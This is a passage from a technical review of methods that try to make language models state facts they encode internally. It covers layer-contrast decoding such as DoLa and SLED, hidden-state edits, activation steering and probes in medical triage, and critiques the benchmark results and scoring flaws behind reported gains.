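If the early layer gives every city the same probability, dividing by its probabilities doesn't change the order of the cities. But this layer's distribution is further from the final one than the useful layer's is, so DoLa would select it if both were candidates. If later layers have displaced the right answer, as happened with Ottawa, DoLa makes the error worse, because it further raises the score of Seattle, which gained probability in those layers. Bypassing the last layers would help in that case.

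### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, has several multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct option gets the highest score, and MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true options. For the 7-billion-parameter model, MC1 rose from 25.6 to 32.2 percent and MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8. On FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a passage, the gains were just under 4 points. For the largest model, MC1 rose only from 30.8 to 31.1 percent, although MC2 rose by almost 18 points.

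When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, much of the improvement came from declining fewer questions. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model's rate of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. Its combined score for truth and information still rose from 31.7 to 49.1, because the share of questions it declined fell from 38.1 to 8.2 percent. A model can therefore score higher on this measure by answering more questions, even if it recalls no additional facts.

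### How SLED estimates the answer

SLED, or "self logits evolution decoding", also uses the changes between layers. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) imagine a "real-world factuality distribution" that gives the next token the probability it would have if the text were true. Ideally, a decoding method would adjust the final logits to match this distribution. Nobody can observe it, but *SLED* treats the training text as a sample from it. This assumption is generous for text from the internet, because some mistakes are more common there than the truth.

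To estimate the missing distribution, SLED treats the path through the layers as if it were a training run. During training, the gradient on the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target's. If the layers between an early one and the final one moved the logits towards the truth, then the early logits minus the final logits should point in roughly the same direction as that gradient. SLED tests each candidate token in turn by assuming that it is the true next token and checking how well the directions agree. For token $i$ and early layer $n$, the score is

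$$m_i^{(n)} = \max\big(\cos(z_n - z_{\text{final}},\; p_n - e_i),\; 0\big)^2$$

where $z_n$ and $p_n$ are the layer's logits and probabilities, and $e_i$ is a list with 1 for token $i$ and 0 for all others. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 or less when they don't agree at all. SLED adds up the scores over all early layers and rescales them to sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues call the result, $m_i$, the model's latent knowledge. At a temperature of 1, the final logits then take one small step towards it:

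$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - r\,(p_i - m_i)$$

The number $r$ is the "evolution rate". SLED updates only the tokens with the highest final logits, usually the top 5 to 50, and gives every other token a logit of about −1,000.

The early logits from the DoLa example minus the final logits are −0.2 for Seattle, −2.7 for Olympia and 0 for Spokane. The cosine is 0.67 when Olympia is assumed to be the true answer and negative for the other two cities, so the latent-knowledge estimate is 1 for Olympia and 0 for the others. With $r = 1$, Seattle's logit falls to 5.0 − 0.667 = 4.33 and Olympia's rises to 4.2 + 0.700 = 4.90. Olympia is now more likely than Seattle, with a probability of 0.62 compared with 0.35.

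### Where SLED and DoLa agree

Both methods assume that the final layer is closer to the truth than the early layers, and that the late changes point towards the right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked the first assumption on 200 true claims from FACTOR, using three Llama 2 models, and found that the final layer fit the text best. This is expected, because training fits the final layer to text directly, and it is weak evidence about questions that the models get wrong. SLED also misses the same kind of case as DoLa. In the example where the correct answer, Olympia, leads in the early layers and then loses to Seattle, SLED's latent-knowledge estimate is 1 for Seattle.

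DoLa picks one early layer and replaces the output distribution with the contrast, whereas SLED combines evidence from all the early layers. SLED changes the original logits only slightly because Zhang and colleagues expect the estimate from those layers to be wrong at times.

Google's account for a general audience, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), instead describes SLED as taking a weighted average of the distributions from all layers. In its main example, ordinary decoding gives Vancouver as the capital of British Columbia, while SLED gives the correct answer, Victoria. In another, a shopper buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10 percent discount. After "6 x 10", the model is about to write "=", but many intermediate layers predict "x", which leads to the correct "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

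The early layers may well favour the wrong token, although that account suggests they already favour the right answer. The published SLED method averages the estimates it gets by comparing each layer with the final one. In the Washington example, a literal average of the two layers would raise Seattle's probability to 0.79.

Other methods extend the trend beyond the last layer. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to each token's logit across the layers and read off the value at a later point. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, criticize methods like DoLa for treating the final layer as the most reliable, and extrapolate past it before contrasting layers. In the DoLa example, one more step of the same size would bring Seattle to 5.2 and Olympia to 6.9. These methods, too, would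 push a displaced answer further down.

### SLED's gains and where they come from

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary decoding, DoLa and SLED on 14 models. The table shows the accuracy of each method on two base versions of Llama 2. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer.

| Test | 7B, ordinary | 7B, DoLa | 7B, SLED | 70B, ordinary | 70B, DoLa | 70B, SLED |
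|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | 58.2 | 62.5 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 77.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 26.9 | 35.1 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| GSM8K | 14.0 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 56.3 | 43.4 | 57.1 |

DoLa does worse than ordinary decoding in most of these comparisons, but it was run with all the early layers as candidates instead of a range selected by validation. Zhang and colleagues note that this hurts its performance. SLED's gains are large on FACTOR but at most about 1.5 points on the other tests.

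Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation for the FACTOR gains. Zhang and colleagues tested SLED on a subset of FACTOR with the 7-billion-parameter base model, varying the evolution rate and the number of tokens SLED keeps. Ordinary decoding scored 52 percent, and SLED's best setting scored 68 percent. With an evolution rate of 0.01 and the top 20 tokens, SLED scored 66.5 percent, even though the latent-knowledge estimate has practically no effect at that rate because no kept logit can move by more than 0.01.

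They present this as evidence that SLED is robust. The result also suggests that most of the gain came from setting the logits of all other tokens to −1,000. FACTOR scores ready-made continuations, and this rule heavily penalises any continuation that contains a token outside the top 20. That may be a good way to spot false continuations, but it doesn't use the early layers. It also can't change an answer that the model writes under greedy decoding, because SLED always keeps the most probable token.

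Google reports that SLED brings gains of up to 16 percent on two difficult datasets with newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and takes only about 4 percent longer to decode than DoLa. The slowdown is larger relative to greedy decoding: in the original tests, with the smallest number of tokens, SLED took 29 percent longer per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 67 percent longer for the largest.

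Reproducing such results takes some effort. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) relied on help from the SLED team and used GSM8K to choose the settings for each model. In one example from the paper, the model was asked whether the comedian Josh Blue, who has a disability, could compete in the Paralympics. Under both greedy decoding and SLED, it correctly explained that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities but then concluded that he could not compete.

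### Longer answers and higher scores

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found a flaw in how DoLa's multiple-choice scores were calculated. The original evaluation summed the log-ratios of an option's tokens without first applying the softmax. Log-ratios can be large positive numbers, and when they are, every extra token raises the total.

If the early layer's prediction is uniform over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, each log-ratio is the token's final log-probability plus 10.4. An option of four tokens and one of ten, each with a log-probability of −1 per token, should score −4 and −10, but with the log-ratios they score about 37 and 94, so the longer option wins. On several TruthfulQA questions, the correct option is the longest. Da Silva and colleagues could raise a model's scores by adding a constant to its logits, with no contrast between layers.

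With the softmax in place, DoLa's MC2 score for LLaMA 7B fell from 64 to 52 percent, still well above the 41 percent for ordinary decoding. Its MC1 score stayed at 32 percent, compared with 26 percent for ordinary decoding, but only with a plausibility cut-off of zero. At the published setting of 0.1, MC1 was about 25 percent, which was no gain. Across ten models, with the best settings for each, DoLa raised MC1 in two, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. The largest drop was from 44 to 39 percent, in Qwen 2 72B.

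They also tracked the probabilities of the right and wrong answers through the layers. In most models, both stayed low until one layer, where they rose sharply together. If that is typical, no earlier layer gives Seattle a high probability and Olympia a low one, so contrasting the layers would do little to favor Olympia.

More recent results seem better for DoLa. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, tested it on six models and found higher TruthfulQA scores in all of them. They also tried choosing the early layer by its attention pattern, or how it weights the earlier words. The best rule depended on the model and the score. For LLaMA 13B, one attention rule beat DoLa on all three TruthfulQA scores, while for the two larger LLaMA models DoLa had the best MC1 and attention rules had the best MC2.

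For Mistral 7B, DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3 percent in this study, but Da Silva and colleagues found no change from 48. The scoring could explain the conflict, because Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol. All four selection rules came within 0.2 points of one another on every score, so the choice of layer seems to have mattered little for this model. In LLaMA 7B, DoLa and the most similar attention rule both mostly picked the shallowest layers available.

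### Early layers with almost no preference

The divergence rule should strongly prefer shallow layers if their output distributions are nearly uniform. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of these distributions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions. Entropy averaged 1.37 for the final output distribution and 11.75 for the early-exit distributions that DoLa used. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early-exit distributions were nearly uniform. On average, fewer than one of the 25 most probable tokens at the early layer was also among the final top 25.

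DoLa then behaves like the middle row in the table of early layers. It subtracts nearly the same number from every token's log-probability, so greedy decoding mostly picks the same token it would have picked without DoLa. The early layers may still contain the information, because DoLa reads them with the raw logit lens, which is biased. A tuned lens would give sharper early distributions, but because it is trained to imitate the final output, it might also remove some of the difference between early and final distributions that DoLa needs.

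Yu and colleagues contrast the full model with a damaged copy of it instead of an early layer. The copy skips the few layers whose removal most reduces accuracy on TruthfulQA. It has an entropy of 2.27 and shares 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, so the contrast is much more informative. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
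|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |

Even the better contrast adds only about half a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose questions are about plain facts. If the contrast were recovering many stored facts, these scores should have risen more. The big changes are on TruthfulQA, mainly because the model gives informative answers much more often.

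### Confident errors

Huang and colleagues tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 wrong answers and 200 right answers, all of which the models had given a high probability. They accepted a setting only if it preserved at least 97 percent of the right answers. Among the settings they list in detail, the best acceptable ones corrected only two to four more answers than they changed from right to wrong.

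Stronger contrasts corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. One setting that used layer 20 of Mistral 7B corrected 22 of the 200 errors and made 16 of the 200 right answers wrong. In a Qwen model, subtracting the logits of the layer just below the top made 99 percent of the right answers wrong and moved the typical rank of the true token from 7 to 4,533.

These settings differ slightly from DoLa. Huang and colleagues subtracted a fraction of one fixed layer's logits from the final logits, without choosing a new layer at every token, and they describe no plausibility cut-off. The full method would probably have done less damage, but it could hardly have corrected more. DoLa's cut-off discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If the top token has a probability above 0.91, the other tokens share less than 0.09, so the cut-off discards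 them all and DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding.

In a separate comparison, an error counted as eliminated if the model corrected it, hedged or declined to answer. The tested version of DoLa eliminated 6.2 percent of confident errors in Mistral 7B and 3.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. But a control run with plain greedy decoding eliminated 3.7 and 3.2 percent, so DoLa's contrast between layers accounts for only 2.5 and 0.2 percentage points.

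### Whether the gains come from recovered facts

Most of these benchmark gains don't show that layer contrast recovered hidden facts. Many come from scoring that favours longer options, from cutting off unlikely tokens, or from models declining fewer questions. On plain factual questions, where recovered knowledge should matter most, the improvements are tiny.

The formulas also limit which answers the methods can recover. With a cut-off of 0.1, DoLa can only promote a token whose logit is within 2.3 of the top token's. For the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "Volvo" about a sixtieth of the probability of "BMW". If the same was true of the first tokens, the cut-off would discard "Volvo". SLED changes each logit by at most the evolution rate $r$, so it can close a gap of no more than $2r$. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied, the right token's logit was about 10 below the top token's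 on average. SLED would need a rate of at least 5 to close such a gap, and accuracy on FACTOR was already falling at that rate. So both methods are suited to right answers that are already close to the top, like Olympia at 0.300, and can't recover most of the answers that a model almost never produces.

For some of the near misses that DoLa corrects, the model may well have stored the right answer. But the contrast could also help simply by penalising famous names, whatever the question. A fair test would start with facts that a model completes correctly in their original passage but gets wrong when asked directly, and count how many DoLa corrects. It would then repeat the count using the early-exit distribution from a different question of the same type, such as one about another state's capital. If DoLa corrected just as many answers this way, the gain would come from a general penalty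 on well-known cities, not from anything the upper layers had added about Washington.

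## Editing internal states to make the right answer win

DoLa and SLED use the model's layers to infer which token should get a higher score. Researchers who already know the right answer can run a more direct experiment by editing the hidden state in that answer's favor and checking whether the model then picks it. This can't correct a model in everyday use, because it requires the answer in advance, but it can show what the right answer lacked at the output layer. Ruscio and Thompson ran this experiment on 13 open models.

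### How the edit works

A token's support is how far the final hidden state extends in that token's direction. If $u_a$ is the vector of the right token $a$, rescaled to a length of 1, the answer's support is $s_a = \langle h, u_a \rangle$. In terms of support, the selection margin over the strongest rival $b$ is

$$m = s_a\,\lVert W_U[a]\rVert - s_b\,\lVert W_U[b]\rVert$$

The edit moves the hidden state along the answer's direction until the answer's support reaches a target $T$:

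$$h' = h + (T - s_a)\,u_a$$

Take a final hidden state of (1, 1) and an answer vector of (2, 0). The vector has length 2 and points along the first axis, so the answer's support is 1 and its logit is 2. With a target of 2.5, the edit changes the hidden state to (2.5, 1) and the answer's logit to 5. Whether that is enough depends on the rival:

| Rival's vector | Answer before | Rival before | Answer after | Rival after |
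|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Both rivals gain from the edit because their vectors point partly in the answer's direction. The first rival gains 1 for every unit of support added, while the answer gains 2, so the answer overtakes that rival once support exceeds 2. The second rival gains as much as the answer and stays 2 ahead, however high the target is.

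Ruscio and Thompson set each model's target to the median support for the right first token on the questions that model answered correctly. The experiment therefore tests whether the model would have answered a failed question correctly if the right answer had had as much support as right answers typically have when the model succeeds.

### Facts a model can read but not write

Each model got 500 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The eight main models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the other five were Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion. A model failed a question if the right answer's first token did not rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each main model failed 358 to 426 of its questions.

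Ruscio and Thompson distinguish whether a model writes an answer from whether the answer can be read from its internal states. The model writes the answer if the first token of the right answer ranks first at the output layer. The answer is readable if a decoding method, applied to the layers between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the model, scores that token above a set of decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's occupations. They used three decoding methods: the logit lens, a trained correction similar to the tuned lens, and a probe. As a control, they trained a second probe on randomly chosen answers labeled as right. The table gives the percentage of failures in which the right answer was readable, as a range across models.

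| Reader | Eight main models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 | 26.8–33.4 |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5 | 33.6–40.7 |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8 | 25.1–27.7 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.0–14.9 | 11.5–13.5 |

In the main models, the trained probe found 14 to 21 percentage points more readable failures than the shuffled one. Some of that difference could come from the trained probe learning which answers are common. If many people in the training questions are politicians, for example, it can score "politician" above "astronomer" for everyone and often be right. The shuffled probe can't learn this because its labels are random. A stricter control would swap the right answers among questions of the same kind, which would keep each answer as common as before but break its link to particular people.

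The three readers also often picked out different questions. Only 10 to 16 percent of failures were readable by all three, so a figure like "a third of failures are readable" depends on which reader is used.

### How often the edit worked

Raising the answer's support to the target put the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of the main models' failures. Random edits of the same size did so in at most 0.6 percent. Setting the rival's support to its typical level in successes, without raising the answer's support, put the right token first in 3 to 8 percent of failures, probably because other wrong tokens were also ahead of it.

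The edit was less effective in Qwen3, especially in the smaller models:

| Qwen3 model | First tokens corrected (%) | Failures where the original rival should stay ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.0 | 50.7 |
| 1.7B | 56.9 | 42.8 |
| 4B | 75.1 | 24.4 |
| 8B | 73.2 | 26.3 |
| 14B | 85.4 | 14.3 |

The last column comes from applying the arithmetic of the two-number example to the unedited hidden states. In all 13 models, the edit corrected none of the failures where this calculation predicted that the rival would stay ahead, and it corrected nearly all the others. The few exceptions involved ties or a third token that overtook both the right answer and the rival. This close agreement is expected because the output layer does the same arithmetic.

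The edit also corrects more failures when the target for the right answer's support is higher. In Llama 3.2 1B, it corrected 32 percent of failures when the target was the 25th percentile of support among successes, 83 percent at the median and 97 percent at the 75th percentile. A large enough increase in support would presumably make many wrong tokens win too. To measure how much of the success is specific to right answers, one could raise support for "Spokane" to the same target on the question about Washington's capital, and do the same with wrong answers to other questions.

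The edit shows that enough support for the right token at the last step makes the model select it, but not why that support was low. The model might never have learned the fact, might have failed to retrieve it from that prompt, or might have retrieved it and then suppressed it in a later layer. Adding the known answer's direction would help in all three cases.

These results come from a corrected version of the paper, published in October 2026. In the original version, from March, Ruscio and Thompson normalised the final hidden state twice by mistake. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the distorted state gave the same top token as the model only 16 percent of the time. They reported that raising the answer's support almost never worked in this model, and they divided the models into those that failed because the right answer was weak and those that failed because its rivals were strong. After they fixed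 the error and revised the prompts, the edit corrected 91 percent of Qwen's failures, and they withdrew the division.

### Why readable answers were not easier to repair

The edit corrected readable failures slightly less often than failures in general, even though an answer that is already readable in the middle layers might seem to need only a small change at the end. Ruscio and Thompson also matched each failure readable with the logit lens to an unreadable one in which the right answer had lost by a similar margin. The readable failure was less likely to be corrected in all eight main models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five.

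The fixed target may be part of the explanation, because an answer that starts with more support gets a smaller increase. Suppose two right answers each trail their rivals by 2 logits and have vectors of length 2. One has a support of 1, and the other, which is readable, has a support of 2. Raising both supports to 2.5 adds 3 logits to the first answer but only 1 to the second. If the rivals' logits don't change, the first answer wins and the readable one still loses.

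The Qwen3 results fit this account. At similar margins, readable answers began with more support in all five models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the calculation predicted that the rival would stay ahead in 50 percent of the readable failures and 20 percent of the unreadable ones. But real token vectors differ in length and the pairs were only roughly matched, so Ruscio and Thompson don't settle on a cause.

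Readable information does affect the output, however. Removing the direction read by the logit lens, at the layer where it read the right answer most strongly, lowered that answer's final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the main models. Removing a random direction of the same size changed the margin by less than 0.1. Those layers were therefore raising the right answer's score, but not enough for the model to output it.

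### The pull of common words

A wrong token can start with an advantage that has nothing to do with the question. To measure this, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all 500 prompts and split the margin into two parts:

$$m = \langle \bar{h},\, W_U[a] - W_U[b] \rangle + \langle h - \bar{h},\, W_U[a] - W_U[b] \rangle$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state. The first part measures which token the model favors on an average prompt, and the second measures what this particular prompt adds.

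In the main models, the average state favored the wrong token in 67 to 82 percent of failures. Its logits also tended to be higher for tokens that are more common in ordinary text, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57. Averaging over Wikipedia passages instead of the test questions gave similar results.

The wrong token can be expected to have some advantage, because in each failure it is the token with the highest logit, and tokens that start with a high baseline are more likely to end up with the highest logit. Comparing right and wrong tokens on questions the model answered correctly would help show how much of the advantage is specific to errors.

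Removing the direction associated with word frequency from the final state usually failed to produce the right answer. It improved the right answer's margin by about 1.1 logits in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.3 in Mistral 7B more than a random edit of the same size did. But it put the right token first in only 2 to 5 percent of the main models' failures, and in Qwen3 it did no better than a random edit. If Seattle wrongly leads Olympia by 4 logits and frequency accounts for 1 of them, removing that 1 still leaves Seattle ahead by 3.

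Fixed corrections worked much better on the logic problems of Yan and colleagues, but those had only three possible answers. A factual answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, and a general penalty on common words raises the rank of every rare token, including the wrong ones.

### From a first token to a full answer

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit while the models wrote their answers. It produced the right first token in 83 to 93 percent of the main models' failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31 to 38 percent. Different answers can share a first token, as San Francisco and San Diego share "San".

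The edit acts after the last layer, so it affects the rest of the answer only through the token it selects. For the rest of the answer, it therefore has the same effect as supplying the right first token directly, which Sok and colleagues did with similarly limited success. As in their experiment, some of the completions may be guesses.

Part of the improvement could also have come from requiring the first token to contain a letter or digit. On the Qwen3 models, this rule alone produced correct full answers for 1.5 to 5 percent of failures, compared with 21 to 37 percent for the rule and the edit together.

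*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* avoids some of the problems with first tokens by adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. It covers Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the instruction-tuned models answered falsely, the correct answer already had substantial probability in 16 to 47 percent of cases, and this share rose with model size. A small change in the logits might then be enough to correct the answer, whereas many of the PopQA answers probably needed a larger change.

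### Transplants between prompts

Ruscio and Thompson also compared successful and failed prompts for the same fact to find which parts of the network account for the difference in outcome. They asked each question in four formats, including one that began with an instruction to answer briefly and one that ended with "The answer is". When a model got a question right in one format and wrong in another, they copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and let the remaining layers run.

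The search covered 500 questions for each main model. The models failed on 358 to 426 questions in the standard format, but the search found only 18 to 45 usable pairs per model, so these small format changes corrected few of the failures. For Qwen3, a longer search found 60 pairs per model.

They copied activations only at the last position in the prompt. As a control, they copied activations from a successful run on a different question. The table gives the percentage of failed prompts for which the model ranked the right token first after the copying.

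| Activations copied | Main models, same question | Main models, different question | Qwen3, same question | Qwen3, different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89 | 0–12 | 67–90 | 0–23 |
| Feed-forward outputs in the last quarter | 50–90 | 0–10 | 57–75 | 0–32 |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64 | 0–36 | 32–57 | 15–23 |

Most of the useful difference was therefore already in the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network. The late feed-forward outputs also carried it, with a statistically significant advantage over the control in all 13 models. Late attention outputs had a significant advantage in only two of the eight main models and two of the five Qwen3 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, attention outputs from a different question worked as often as those from the same question, which suggests some of the benefit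 came from the successful format rather than the fact.

Copying the outputs of an equally large group of middle layers also worked, in 39 to 74 percent of the main models' pairs, and copying from early layers worked in 21 to 45 percent. The useful difference therefore doesn't come from one place. Copying the hidden state at the layer where the logit lens read the answer most strongly did not work significantly better than copying it at another layer in the same part of the network.

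The control is limited because a hidden state copied from a question about France may already contain "Paris" and would then naturally fail to produce "Olympia". Similarly, a successful transplant may only copy an answer the other run had already found. The transplants show where the two runs differ and which differences affect the result, but not where the model stores the fact or why one format retrieved it.

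Still, these pairs are better evidence of unused knowledge than the support edit, because the model produced the right answer in another format without researchers adding that answer's direction. Some pairs could come from a lucky guess in one format, since getting the answer right once was enough.

### Steering without knowing the answer

A practical method can use a direction that separates true answers from false ones in general, without being given the answer to each question. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential early version in *Inference-Time Intervention*. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work separately. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head of LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and the best probe classified 83 percent of held-out answers correctly.

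They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, they calculated the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. While the model writes, the method adds a fixed push to the head's output $x$ at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 15. The push is the same for every question. The table gives TruthfulQA scores before and after the intervention, including for Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models based on LLaMA.

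| Model | Truthful answers (%) | Truth and information combined (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The direction of the push matters, because pushing in a random direction raised LLaMA's combined score by less than a point. But the models' written answers improved far more than their multiple-choice scores. If the push mainly helped models rank true answers above false ones, both should have risen substantially. Some of the improvement in truthfulness came from giving less informative answers. The combined score is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, so Vicuna's figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Li and colleagues found that stronger pushes led to more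 replies of "I have no comment". Putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave LLaMA a combined score of 49.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for the intervention.

The same directions helped less on questions about ordinary facts. LLaMA's accuracy at ranking a true answer above a plausible false one rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, where random guessing would score 50, and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA. Newer methods can keep answers more informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that its method raised Llama 3 8B's combined TruthfulQA score by about 17 percent while keeping more than 96 percent of answers informative.

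A direction that detects truth well may still be a poor one to push along. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found one direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, as well as narrower directions that worked for only one kind. They pushed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along each of them and tested it on 1,024 difficult factual questions. For each question, they measured

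$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

where the wrong answer came from another question of the same type. The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A rise of 0.05 is tiny: if the wrong answer were ten times as probable as the right one, it would still be about 9.5 times as probable afterwards.

Even that would overstate the benefit for most errors, because the narrow directions did almost nothing when the model preferred the wrong answer and helped most when it was already confident in the right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the output. They tested only one layer and one strength of push, so other settings might work better, but their results give little reason to expect that pushing along the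 general direction would recover facts such as the maker of the Volvo B58.

### A test in medical triage

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge work on models' internal states by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard in medicine. It gave models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45 percent), while a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

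Basu and colleagues describe the difference between these two figures as a 53-point gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the AUC measures ranking while the 45 percent depends on the model's decision threshold. The probe's overall accuracy was 96 percent and the model's was 70 percent.

The probe may also have learned something other than medical danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient records. A rule that classified messages only by whether they were real would have an AUC of about 0.83 and be right 80 percent of the time. The probe's AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, so much of the signal probably came from word choice. A probe trained and tested only on the physician's messages would more fairly measure what the model encodes.

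A second problem is that the program used to score the model's responses looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" but missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the measured detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, so the model had in fact flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

The table shows the best reported result, under the original scoring, for each of the four methods tried for correcting the missed hazards. The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through a layer of named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen.

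| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Raising features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing the hidden state at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing the hidden state at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard-related concepts did no better than changing random ones. The features in the second row came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split hidden states into many separate features. Basu and colleagues attribute the complete lack of effect to later layers compensating for the change. The edit could also have been too weak, since raising random features changed nothing either.

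The two pushes in the last rows used the direction from missed hazards to detected ones. They helped only at high strength. At a strength of 1, the push at layer 23 corrected five hazards and lost five, about the same as a random push. At 5, it gained 10 cases while a random push lost 6, so the direction probably matters. At 10, it had a net gain of 15, but the researchers ran out of computing time for a random control.

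The scoring problem could bias the estimates of the edits' effects, although Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the same program scored the responses before and after the edits. If a push changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", the program would count a missed hazard as corrected, even though the advice was the same. The table also covers only real hazards, so it doesn't show any false alarms that a push towards urgent advice might cause among the harmless messages.

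Steering may have been so difficult partly because of where the information sits in the text. The probe averaged over all the tokens in the message, but the model chooses its next word from the last token's hidden state. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared these positions in three open models on 60 medical cases, asking for either free text or a letter from A to D while keeping the patient description the same. A probe on the description could tell emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats, but the signal was weaker at the token just before the letter.

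In the two Gemma models, features linked to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91 percent of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter, and the medical features the researchers had identified accounted for none. The measurement ignores indirect effects through earlier layers, so the medical information could still have influenced the choice that way. When answering in free text instead of multiple choice, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was 17 points more accurate, but the 12-billion-parameter one was 10 points less accurate.

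If the last token doesn't receive enough information about the patient, a probe can find that information elsewhere in the text even though the model doesn't use it to answer. Applying a fixed change at the last token then shifts every case in the same direction without supplying the missing information. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a human. This would avoid steering the model, but the probe would first have to work on messages that all come from the same source.

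## Comparing models before and after post-training

After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune chat models on example conversations, train them to favor the better of two responses, and reward them for answers that pass automated checks. This post-training could widen or narrow the gap between the facts a model encodes and the answers it gives.

Post-training can change what a model has stored, how it ranks possible answers, or how willing it is to answer at all. It can also make the model more confident without changing its answer. In this invented example, the logits start at 5.0 for Seattle, 4.2 for Olympia and 3.0 for "I don't know":

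| Change to the logits | Seattle | Olympia | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.085 |
| Olympia rises by 1.3 | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 |
| "I don't know" rises by 2.5 | 0.323 | 0.145 | 0.532 |
| All three double | 0.820 | 0.165 | 0.015 |

These numbers might not change if the model lost the fact itself, because it already answers "Seattle". To detect the loss, one would have to check whether the model can still complete an encyclopedia passage with "Olympia".

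### More errors at high confidence

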